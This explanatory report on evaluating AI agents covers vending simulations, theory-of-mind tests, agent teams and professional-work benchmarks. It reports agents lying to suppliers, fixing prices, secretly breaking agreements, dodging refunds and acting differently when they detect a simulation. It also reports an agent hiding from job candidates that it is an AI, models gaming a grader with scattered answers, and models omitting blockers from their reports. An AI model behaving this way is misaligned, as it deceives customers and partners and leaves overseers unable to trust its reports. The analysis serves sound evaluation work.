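Several of the agents that earned the most did so partly by cheating. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 avoided refunds, made false claims to suppliers and organised a cartel to keep prices up. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers, broke agreements with competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

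Some of this happened in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents compete at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. In a round on 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to agree on a minimum price and immediately undercut them. Opus 5 then made similar agreements while secretly lowering its prices, and broke 11 of them. Retail Systems and TechRepublic report Opus 5's $11,182 as a result of this contest, but TechFeed, whose account is more detailed, attributes it to the solo test.

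Cheating does not guarantee a higher profit. Opus 5 broke far more agreements than GPT-5.6 Sol and still finished behind it. Fable 5 did poorly, although Distill Intelligence reports that it formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing than before, no deception and lower earnings. Honesty may have cost Opus 4.8 some money, but Anthropic's documentation for the model also mentions weakness against adversarial agents, so others may have cheated it.

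The simulation's instructions tell the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. Some people who discussed the results compared the test to a board game in which bluffing is part of play, while others argued that a model with sound values should refuse to lie whatever its instructions. The instructions alone cannot explain the deception, since Andon Labs found none when Opus 4.8 took the test. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that training can reward bad behaviour while leaving models reluctant to think of themselves as bad, so they find ways to justify what they do.

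Agents may also behave differently if they detect that they are in a simulation, where nobody real will suffer. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the model detected this, and Retail Systems reports the same of the three models in the July contest. An agent that lies to imaginary suppliers might treat real ones honestly, but an employer cannot count on this. Andon Labs' co-founder has warned against letting such agents run real businesses unsupervised. Opus 5 had also done well in more ordinary tests, and TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described it as having the lowest rate of deception among its recent models.

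These agents fail in the opposite way to Claudius, which gave money away to please people. They keep pursuing their goal, but they treat it as maximizing the bank balance. An employer who asks for profit also expects the agent to obey the law and keep its customers, usually without saying so. A score that counts only money will rank the more ruthless agent higher, because the simulation ends after a year, before any lawsuits.

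### How simulated profits can mislead

A simulation can overstate an agent's ability because its designers have to imagine the difficulties in advance. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, but a designer would be unlikely to think of adding an illegal onion contract or a disputed vote on the manager's name. The simulation also lets agents sell extremely valuable goods, and Andon Labs deliberately set no upper limit on profit. An agent could therefore get a very high score with a strategy that would fail in a real office shop.

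The simulation can also understate ability. Every model has to work with the same tools and the same small context, while a business that relied on an agent would probably build it a better harness, as Anthropic did for Claudius. The rival agents and suppliers may also be more dishonest than most real ones. So the simulation is better for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting what a model would earn.

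Tests in real businesses give fewer results, and each takes much longer. According to AI Engineer, a site for people who build AI systems, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm in 2026. The company signed a three-year lease for the shop and put an agent called Luna in charge of staff, prices and stock. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* describes how Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone, hired people, chose the products and commissioned a mural. Luna did not tell some candidates that it was an AI, because it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job.

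*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from 13 days into the project, mentions growing revenue, a book club and deals to sell local artists' work, but also suppliers who stopped replying. It adds that novelty brings people in only once. Two weeks of rising sales are weak evidence of a profitable shop, since sales start from nothing and the rent continues for three years. Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, has made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor and accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity. That was good judgment if the guests come back as paying customers; otherwise it was another giveaway.

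An employer can use a simulation to rule out weak agents, then give the best one a small real budget with a limit on losses. The employer should write down beforehand what the agent may not do for profit, and record every refund, promise and exception it makes. Some customers should try to trick the agent, and others should offer it good deals, as the Irn-Bru customer did, because an agent can refuse every bad deal and still miss the good ones. If a person runs a similar shop with the same budget and tools, the employer will also find out how much money there was to make.

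## Testing whether an agent understands the people it works with

Customers talked the AI agent running Anthropic's shop into giving away stock, but nobody could tell from the losses whether the agent was too obliging or failed to understand what the customers were trying to do. Mumford argues that joint planning requires theory of mind, so an employer has reason to test for it separately. Psychologists have tested children for theory of mind for decades, and researchers have adapted those tests for language models.

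### The false-belief test

In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person taking the test must say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it. Someone who answers "the box" is reporting where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is.

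Passing shows that a person can keep track of someone else's belief separately from the facts, but not that they can work out what Sally wants or how she feels. The test also provides all the relevant information and a direct question, which rarely happens at work. Suppose the brother in the trust case withdraws his offer while the client is on a plane. A good lawyer realises, without being asked, that the client will land believing the dispute is nearly over, and leaves a message before the client tells the rest of the family.

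### The dispute over language models

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the psychologist Michal Kosinski found GPT-3.5 answered 93% of false-belief questions correctly, about the level of a nine-year-old. But models train on many versions of the Sally-Anne false-belief story and might only be repeating it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks. GPT-4, a stronger model, did about as well on these as six-year-olds.

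Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed that small changes to the stories could make models fail. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but failed to recognise that the person would now know the bag contained popcorn.

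In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony and hints, but had trouble recognising faux pas. People also sometimes failed altered versions of the false-belief stories, so a failure like the one with the transparent bag doesn't by itself distinguish models from people.

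Harder tests soon followed, including one cited in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). It used generated stories in which characters come and go, pass on messages and move objects. On stories chosen for their difficulty, GPT-4o got 9% of the questions right and Llama-3.1-70B got none right.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

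An employee seldom has to state what a colleague believes, but often has to act on it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, designed a test that separates the two. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations in which one person lacks a piece of information. In one, a tube of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the till. The model answers three questions:

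- Does Mary know about the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- If she pays, is that reasonable?

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The researchers later added GPT-5. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether that is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
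| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that Mary did not know about the mould, yet its judgements of her behaviour were less accurate than random guessing. Scores that low mean that a model is consistently blaming people for failing to act on facts that only the reader knows. An agent that reviewed colleagues' decisions this way would be unfair to them, even if it could correctly say what they had known.

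Telling a model to think step by step helped much less than reminding it of its own answer to the first question. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, and never considered that the neighbour could not see it. The reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score for judging behaviour from 24.9% to 84.1%. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o judged only 42.2% of the cases correctly.

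These models are old, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the gap again in October, but only in small open models, and left open whether the strongest models have it. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Examples with answers also helped, though they sometimes improved predictions while making judgements worse.

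A harness could supply such reminders by making the agent write down what each person knows before it sends a message or makes a decision. This may not be enough when people's states of mind change over time. On a test of such changes, Saxena and colleagues gave three models tables of each character's mental states, and the best model still answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly. If stronger models have the same weakness, a good record of what a client wanted each week will not ensure that an agent understands why the client changed their mind.

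### Bringing about a belief

Other researchers have turned the false-belief test into a task for agents. In Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, the model receives a goal such as making Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is really in the box. It has to achieve this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, without telling anyone anything. The researchers also gave each model a story in which the same goal had already been achieved, and asked what the characters believed. These are the success rates for goals that involved a false belief:

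| Model | Answering questions | Bringing the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The models answered questions about equally well but differed greatly when they had to act, so an employer who relied on the questions would have had no reason to prefer GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. Slater and colleagues do not know why it had no gap between answering and acting, but suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks that require action. That would fit GPT-5's poor results on SimpleToM, which consists only of questions.

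Models and people were both better at bringing about true beliefs than false ones. This is mildly reassuring, because an honest employee mostly needs to make sure colleagues have the facts. The models' results varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base. Unlike real colleagues, the characters went wherever the model sent them.

### Understanding people or only appearing to

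An agent can respond suitably to what people believe without representing their beliefs. For example, an agent that sends every client a daily update will inform a client who missed news while on a plane, but only by luck. Researchers have tried to find out how models arrive at their answers by examining their internal workings and modelling their choices.

Sahin and colleagues took the internal approach, mainly with a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B. They studied its attention heads, the small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on two nearly identical stories, one in which Alice doesn't see a food truck move and one in which she does. They then copied one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how much the model's answer shifted.

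The researchers found one group of attention heads that detects whether a belief is out of date, and a later group that retrieves the old or the new location. Mostly the same heads performed these functions when the story was about a photograph taken before the truck moved, or when the text was computer code that copied a list before changing it. The researchers also measured how the heads' activity differed between outdated and current photographs, and added that difference to the heads' activity while the model read about Alice. This shifted the model's answers about her belief slightly more than adding the equivalent difference from stories about beliefs.

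The model was therefore probably not reciting a memorised story. It seems to treat Alice's belief much like an old photograph, as a record that no longer matches the world. Recognising outdated records is enough to predict what the client on the plane will think. But it gives no reason to expect the model to distinguish a client who thinks the offer is too low from one who is furious with a brother, because neither has an outdated belief. The study does not rule out other mechanisms that are specific to minds, and stronger models may work differently.

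In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations, so a player did well by anticipating it. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from what people earned.

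Three other models earned more when they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own:

| Model | Points without a prediction | Points with a prediction | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

DeepSeek and Gemini's predictions were no better than chance, so they cannot have improved by understanding the employer. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more points, so the extra step may have helped by making the models less predictable. Someone who saw only the points would have concluded that all three models understood the employer.

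An employer can test whether an agent's behaviour depends on what people know, even though they can't examine its attention heads. They could run the withdrawn-offer scenario twice, copying the client into the brother's email only the first time. An agent that understands the situation will break the news if the client hasn't seen the email, and discuss what to do next if they have. An agent that sends the same message both times is following a routine that ignores what the client knows.

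### Pursuing a goal through conversation

Negotiating a settlement takes a series of exchanges, each of which depends on the other side's last reply. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, tested whether models that pursue goals well when using software tools can do the same in conversation. They used four kinds of dialogue:

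- social situations in which each side has a private goal
- emotional support for someone in distress
- persuading someone to give part of a $2 payment to charity
- bargaining over second-hand goods as the buyer.

In an ordinary chat, a model reasons before each reply, and the software then usually discards the reasoning. The researchers instead made the model speak by calling a tool. The other person's answer came back as the tool's result, just as the contents of a file would, and the model kept its earlier reasoning. The model itself, its goal and the actions open to it stayed the same. Two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, took part in 15,678 conversations, and both did better on all four tasks when they spoke through the tool:

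| Measure | Qwen, chat | Qwen, tool | DeepSeek, chat | DeepSeek, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal achieved (out of 10) | 8.19 | 8.66 | 8.09 | 8.41 |
| Quality of support (out of 4) | 1.69 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Average donation | $0.68 | $0.76 | $0.67 | $0.69 |
| Buyer's margin | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The buyer's margin is 1 if the buyer pays their target price and 0 if the price is halfway between the two sides' targets. If the buyer hopes to pay $80 and the seller hopes for $120, Qwen's improvement is like paying about $85 instead of $90.

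Keeping the reasoning does not explain the gains. When Qwen kept it in an ordinary chat, its margin rose only to 0.57 and its other three scores fell slightly. The models also reasoned more briefly when they used the tool. Chen and colleagues think the format lets models apply habits they learned as agents, which is plausible but unproven.

Some of the improvement looks like attention to the other person. In 13 of 18 support conversations that the researchers examined closely, models using the tool asked questions that drew out new information, compared with 2 in ordinary chat. One model learned that a job-seeker had no graphic design experience and suggested building a portfolio. When the job-seeker found freelance work daunting, the model suggested a small personal project instead. But the researchers picked these scenarios because the tool helped most there.

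The gains in bargaining require less understanding of the other person. Models using the tool opened with lower offers, conceded more and still ended up paying less. An employer could get some of the same benefit from a rule to start with a low offer. Similarly, donations rose mainly in cases where the model in ordinary chat had opened by suggesting a small sum and the model using the tool had not.

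AI models played the other side in all these conversations and scored the social and support tasks, so the results may not carry over to people. A higher score can also be bad for the person on the other side. For example, a lawyer who uses such an agent to negotiate with a client's brother may want a good price but also want the family to stay on speaking terms.

### Asking questions and reporting obstacles

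When instructions are unclear, an agent has to judge whether the person who wrote them would want to be asked. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps itself and asks when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model makes sensible assumptions where it can, but waits before making consequential decisions. OpenAI also says earlier models sometimes mistook a correction for a new goal and lost track of the original request.

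An employer can test whether an agent knows when to ask questions by leaving two gaps in an assignment. For example, the instructions for a trust's accounts might omit the date format and which of two bank accounts belongs to the trust. The agent should choose the format itself and ask about the account. The evaluator should count needless questions as well as missed ones, because counting only missed questions would favour an agent that asks about everything.

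Agents also have to tell their managers when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* has a section on "Blocker Deception".

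Such an omission creates a real false-belief problem. A manager who receives finished accounts will assume the agent had all the bank statements. If one was missing, the agent has information that the manager lacks, and it should foresee that the manager will rely on the accounts. An agent might leave out the obstacle because it does not foresee this reliance, or because its training rewarded reports that sounded complete. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, so the models could often report obstacles but had not done so unprompted. The reminders in SimpleToM had a similar effect.

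Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that some early testers of the new models encountered unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks that ended too early, though OpenAI believes some of them had missed last-minute improvements. An employer can test an agent's reporting by removing a necessary file from an assignment and giving the agent's report to a manager who has not seen the run. If the manager would approve the work, the report has failed, even if it mentions the missing file near the end.

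### Responsibility in teams of agents

People in a group often leave a problem to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found the same pattern among AI agents. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

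The agents were told to produce a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even treating only 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behavior alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor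 guide to its behavior in a team on another task.

In the logs of the sepsis runs, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some treated the fix as somebody else's job. These differences may explain why teams did worse. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained less of the gap on the news task.

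Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's files, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out what safety required. The document alone did not lead agents to test more, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious.

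Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they treated the single agent's choice as the right one, which an employer with a tight budget might dispute. But the remedy is easy and familiar. A law firm that divides a case among several agents should assign one of them, or a person, to make sure that the papers as a whole serve the client.

### Whether a job needs theory of mind

Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, argue that AI agents will need theory of mind to compete for work. Employers can't directly observe a worker's ability or effort, so they rely on reputation. To get hired, an agent therefore has to reason about what clients believe and what its rivals will do. This is a good argument about freelancers that choose their own contracts and maximise their own profit, but it applies much less to an agent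 whose employer has already bought it and assigns its work.

Within a job, explicit instructions can replace a surprising amount of social understanding. When agents left problems to one another, naming a safety lead made up for it, and instructions in Codex reduced the number of obstacles that models failed to mention. Approval rules also help prevent unintended actions, such as sharing a dashboard too widely or deleting data. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra caused 89% fewer of these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and asking for confirmation and adding automated review reduced them further.

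Like the rules that coordinate routine work, these remedies cover only problems that someone foresaw. A rule to tell clients everything would not help, because important messages would be lost among trivial ones. Records are also limited, since a file may show that a client agreed to settle but not that the client was reluctant.

An agent that repairs servers can do without theory of mind, and one that prepares accounts for a manager can partly replace it with rules, but an agent working as a lawyer or a sales manager needs it. An employer unsure how much a job requires it can test the agent on past cases where a misunderstanding affected the outcome. The agent first gets only the original messages, then a reminder to consider what each person knew, and finally an experienced colleague's notes. If the reminder is enough, the agent's harness can supply it. If the agent succeeds only with the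 notes, the employer will still need the colleague.

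## Measuring how much of a real job an agent does alone

When an agent prepares a trust's accounts, a person may still have to find the bank statements, explain what the client wants and check the result. The share of the job that the agent does alone depends on how much of this surrounding work it takes over. In some tests of professional work, the test designers do nearly all of it in advance, while in others the agent has to search an office's files or deliver a whole project. AI companies have also begun to publish records of the work agents do for the companies' own staff. The work in these records is closer to a real job, but nobody controls which tasks are included.

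### Assignments that come with everything needed

OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to test models on work from 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. The model receives a request and the relevant files, and produces something like a report or a spreadsheet. Other members of the profession compare the result with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the expert slightly less than half the time.

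APEX has a similar design. It comes from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training material for AI. An expert writes a request, attaches documents and lists the criteria a good answer has to meet. The score is the average share of criteria met.

Scores on GDPval's public tasks are now high, but Mercor also has an extended version with tasks held back from developers. These are the scores of five models, in per cent:

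| Model | Public tasks | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 |

Fable 5 did worst on the public tasks and best on the extended version. Developers may have trained some of the other models on material that resembles the public tasks. The new tasks may also be harder, but that alone would not easily explain this reversal. An employer who relied on the public scores would have rejected the model that did best on unfamiliar work.

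An agent could get a perfect score on such a test without doing the whole job, because whoever wrote the request had already decided what to produce and which files mattered. In the trust case, the test would begin after the lawyer had decided to draft a settlement and gathered the papers.

### Finding the information in an office

APEX-Agents tests agents on tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent works in a simulated office with files and applications, and has to find what it needs. When *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced the test in January, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks. Models were then scoring between 64% and 78% on the original APEX, so they seemed to lose most of their ability when they had to find information themselves.

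The scoring accounts for some of that gap. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* distinguishes the mean score, the average share of criteria met, from Pass@1, the share of tasks on which the agent meets every criterion in a single attempt. The 24.0% was a Pass@1 score, while the APEX figures were mean scores. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would have a mean score of 90% but a Pass@1 of 35% (0.9¹⁰). Pass@1 is the better measure of what an agent does alone, because a person has to find and fix anything the agent misses.

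Those figures are now out of date, as Mercor had recorded a Pass@1 of 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash by mid-2026. In July, the company discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". It worked because the grading only checked whether the correct answer appeared somewhere in the response. A lawyer who gave a client two values for the family house, one of them correct, would not have finished the valuation.

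The revised test has 80 tasks for each of the three professions. Experts audited the tasks three times to make sure each had one right answer and the agent could find it. A new AI grader gives no credit for hedged answers. It wrongly rejects 8.0% of correct items, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary grader.

The information an agent needs is often in an email or an old spreadsheet, and models differ greatly in how often they look for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the office's communications in 93.1% of runs. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although both had been told that the files and messages could contain useful context. When Kimi K3 did search, its success on a task rose by 29.7%. Bennett and colleagues conclude that failing to search lowered both models' scores. An employer could probably recover some of this loss by using a harness that requires a search before work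 begins.

Fable 5.1, the best model at the September launch, scored 68.6%. According to Mercor, Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 82.4% and Sonnet 5.5 75.5%, with margins of error between four and five points. The rise from 24.0% overstates how much the models have improved, because clearer tasks raised scores in general. The increase from 68.6% to 82.4% is better evidence of improvement because it came after the revision.

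Employers also need an agent that succeeds every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the tasks in all four of its runs, the highest share of any model at the launch. If its chance of success had been the same on every task and independent between runs, it would have needed a single-run success rate (Pass@1) of about 87% to reach that share (0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57), but no model then scored above 68.6%. Its successes must therefore have been concentrated on particular tasks, much as METR found with its own tests. A firm that identifies those tasks can rely on the agent for them.

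High scores on APEX-Agents may not carry over fully to a firm's own work, because developers can train their agents on similar tasks. The test is mostly private, but Mercor also licenses more than 50,000 tasks created by the same network of experts. A firm can check how well an agent handles its own work by testing it on a few old assignments, without tidying the original emails and files.

### Whole freelance projects

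The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can deliver complete projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

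The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best agent's automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5 had the highest rate, according to Human Progress. The new models also had better harnesses than the earlier ones, so the increase reflects improvements in both the models and the software around them. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so 16.1% probably understates what agents can do now.

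The automation rate counts every project equally, although some are much larger than others. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives a total of over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of more than 25 hours a project. But half of the projects took about 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety. If an agent completed 39 projects, about 16% of the 240, and each was of median length, it would have done roughly 450 hours of work, less than 8% of the total.

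The kind of work explains much of the gap between 16.1% on this test and the far higher scores on APEX-Agents. A freelancer may have to judge whether a building looks right or a cut in a video comes too late. METR (2026) reported that its time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived images poorly. The Remote Labor Index is therefore more relevant to a design studio, and APEX-Agents is more relevant to a law firm.

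The standard of success is also higher. If an agent models a whole building correctly but gets the staircase wrong, the evaluators may reject the project, even though a freelancer could fix the staircase in an hour. The automation rate counts only work that needs no such help, so it can stay low even if agents save freelancers a lot of time.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could automate whole professions. A freelance project starts with a clear brief and ends with a delivery, whereas the client in the trust case may change the brief several times, and the lawyer still has the client after delivering the papers.

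### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Records of real work include the unclear requests and missing files that designers leave out of tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff use agents. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks that researchers had delegated. It grouped them by the estimated time a human would need and counted successes only where it could find evidence of the outcome, leaving uncertain cases out of the results. If 40 tasks in 100 succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Agents also tend to do best on work with a clear outcome, so leaving out the uncertain cases probably raises the published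 rate.

OpenAI's November figures count tasks that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so these figures are not directly comparable with those published in September.

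These rates depend on which tasks the researchers delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of the two kinds, agents would succeed on 52% overall. If monitoring then grew to four-fifths of the total, the rate would rise to 68% even if the agents had not improved.

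The rates could also understate how much the agents improved. The September report found that researchers delegated more long and high-level tasks as the year went on, and the rates would be too low a measure of improvement if researchers also gave agents harder work within each time band. OpenAI cautions that its figures do not separate the agents' ability from changes in what people assign. A company could separate the two by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

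According to the September report, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If 60 in 100 tasks of this length succeeded, fewer than 30 did so without help. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so the number of interventions does not measure how much work the person did.

The 46% figure is also not the share of a researcher's job that agents do, because a researcher may delegate only part of the job. Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week delegates tasks that would have taken 20 hours, and agents finish 40% of that work unaided. The agents have done eight hours' worth, or a fifth of the week's work, before subtracting the time the researcher spent briefing and checking.

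The September report gives some idea of which work people still do. It sorts AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but very little of the text they produced was high-level planning. Researchers still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

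The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of all the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with each task weighted by the time it would take a human. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the share that Claude did alone must have been smaller. The figure also depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

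### Why the records fall below METR's horizons

Naam's ratios mentioned earlier, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, compare METR-based horizons with workplace records for the same models. Naam also estimates that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

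It may seem strange that agents with a 12-minute horizon can finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's curve, described earlier, shows how both can be true. Taking three hours and six hours as typical lengths for OpenAI's two bands, a curve through each pair of success rates gives these results:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
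| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because the October curve is flatter. Agents had become much better at long tasks, but on this curve they would still fail a fifth of tasks that take a person only 17 minutes. These figures are rough, and the 80% horizons assume that the curve holds for tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. But they roughly agree with Naam's figure of 12 minutes, and with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted.

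Naam attributes much of the gap to how the test tasks were chosen, since they are tidier than most work. A request at work might refer to a file that someone has moved, or depend on a decision from a meeting the agent doesn't know about. These problems can cause failures on short tasks as easily as on long ones, which would produce the flat curve.

One of three objections discussed in an addendum to Naam's post is that Naam used the wrong measure. METR has not measured precise horizons for the newest models, so Naam estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but an error of that size would not close a 33-fold gap.

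Another objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, would not explain the 33-fold gap, because Naam compared workplace results with benchmark estimates for the same models. The possibility does matter for forecasts about AI in general, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

The third objection, that some tasks at work are impossible, is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system that the agent has no permission to change, whereas METR normally uses tasks that people have completed. If a fifth of the tasks at a company were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80% of them, and an 80% horizon would not measure its skill. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have finished 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 41% of the longer ones. The implied 80% horizon would then roughly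 double, to a little over half an hour, but most of the gap would remain.

A difference in how METR and OpenAI count hours may explain more. METR times professionals who are new to a task and can take many times as long as experienced staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, an hour in its records may correspond to several hours in METR's tests. OpenAI also counts a run as unsuccessful if a researcher stepped in, even when the agent might have recovered alone, whereas nobody steps in during METR's tests.

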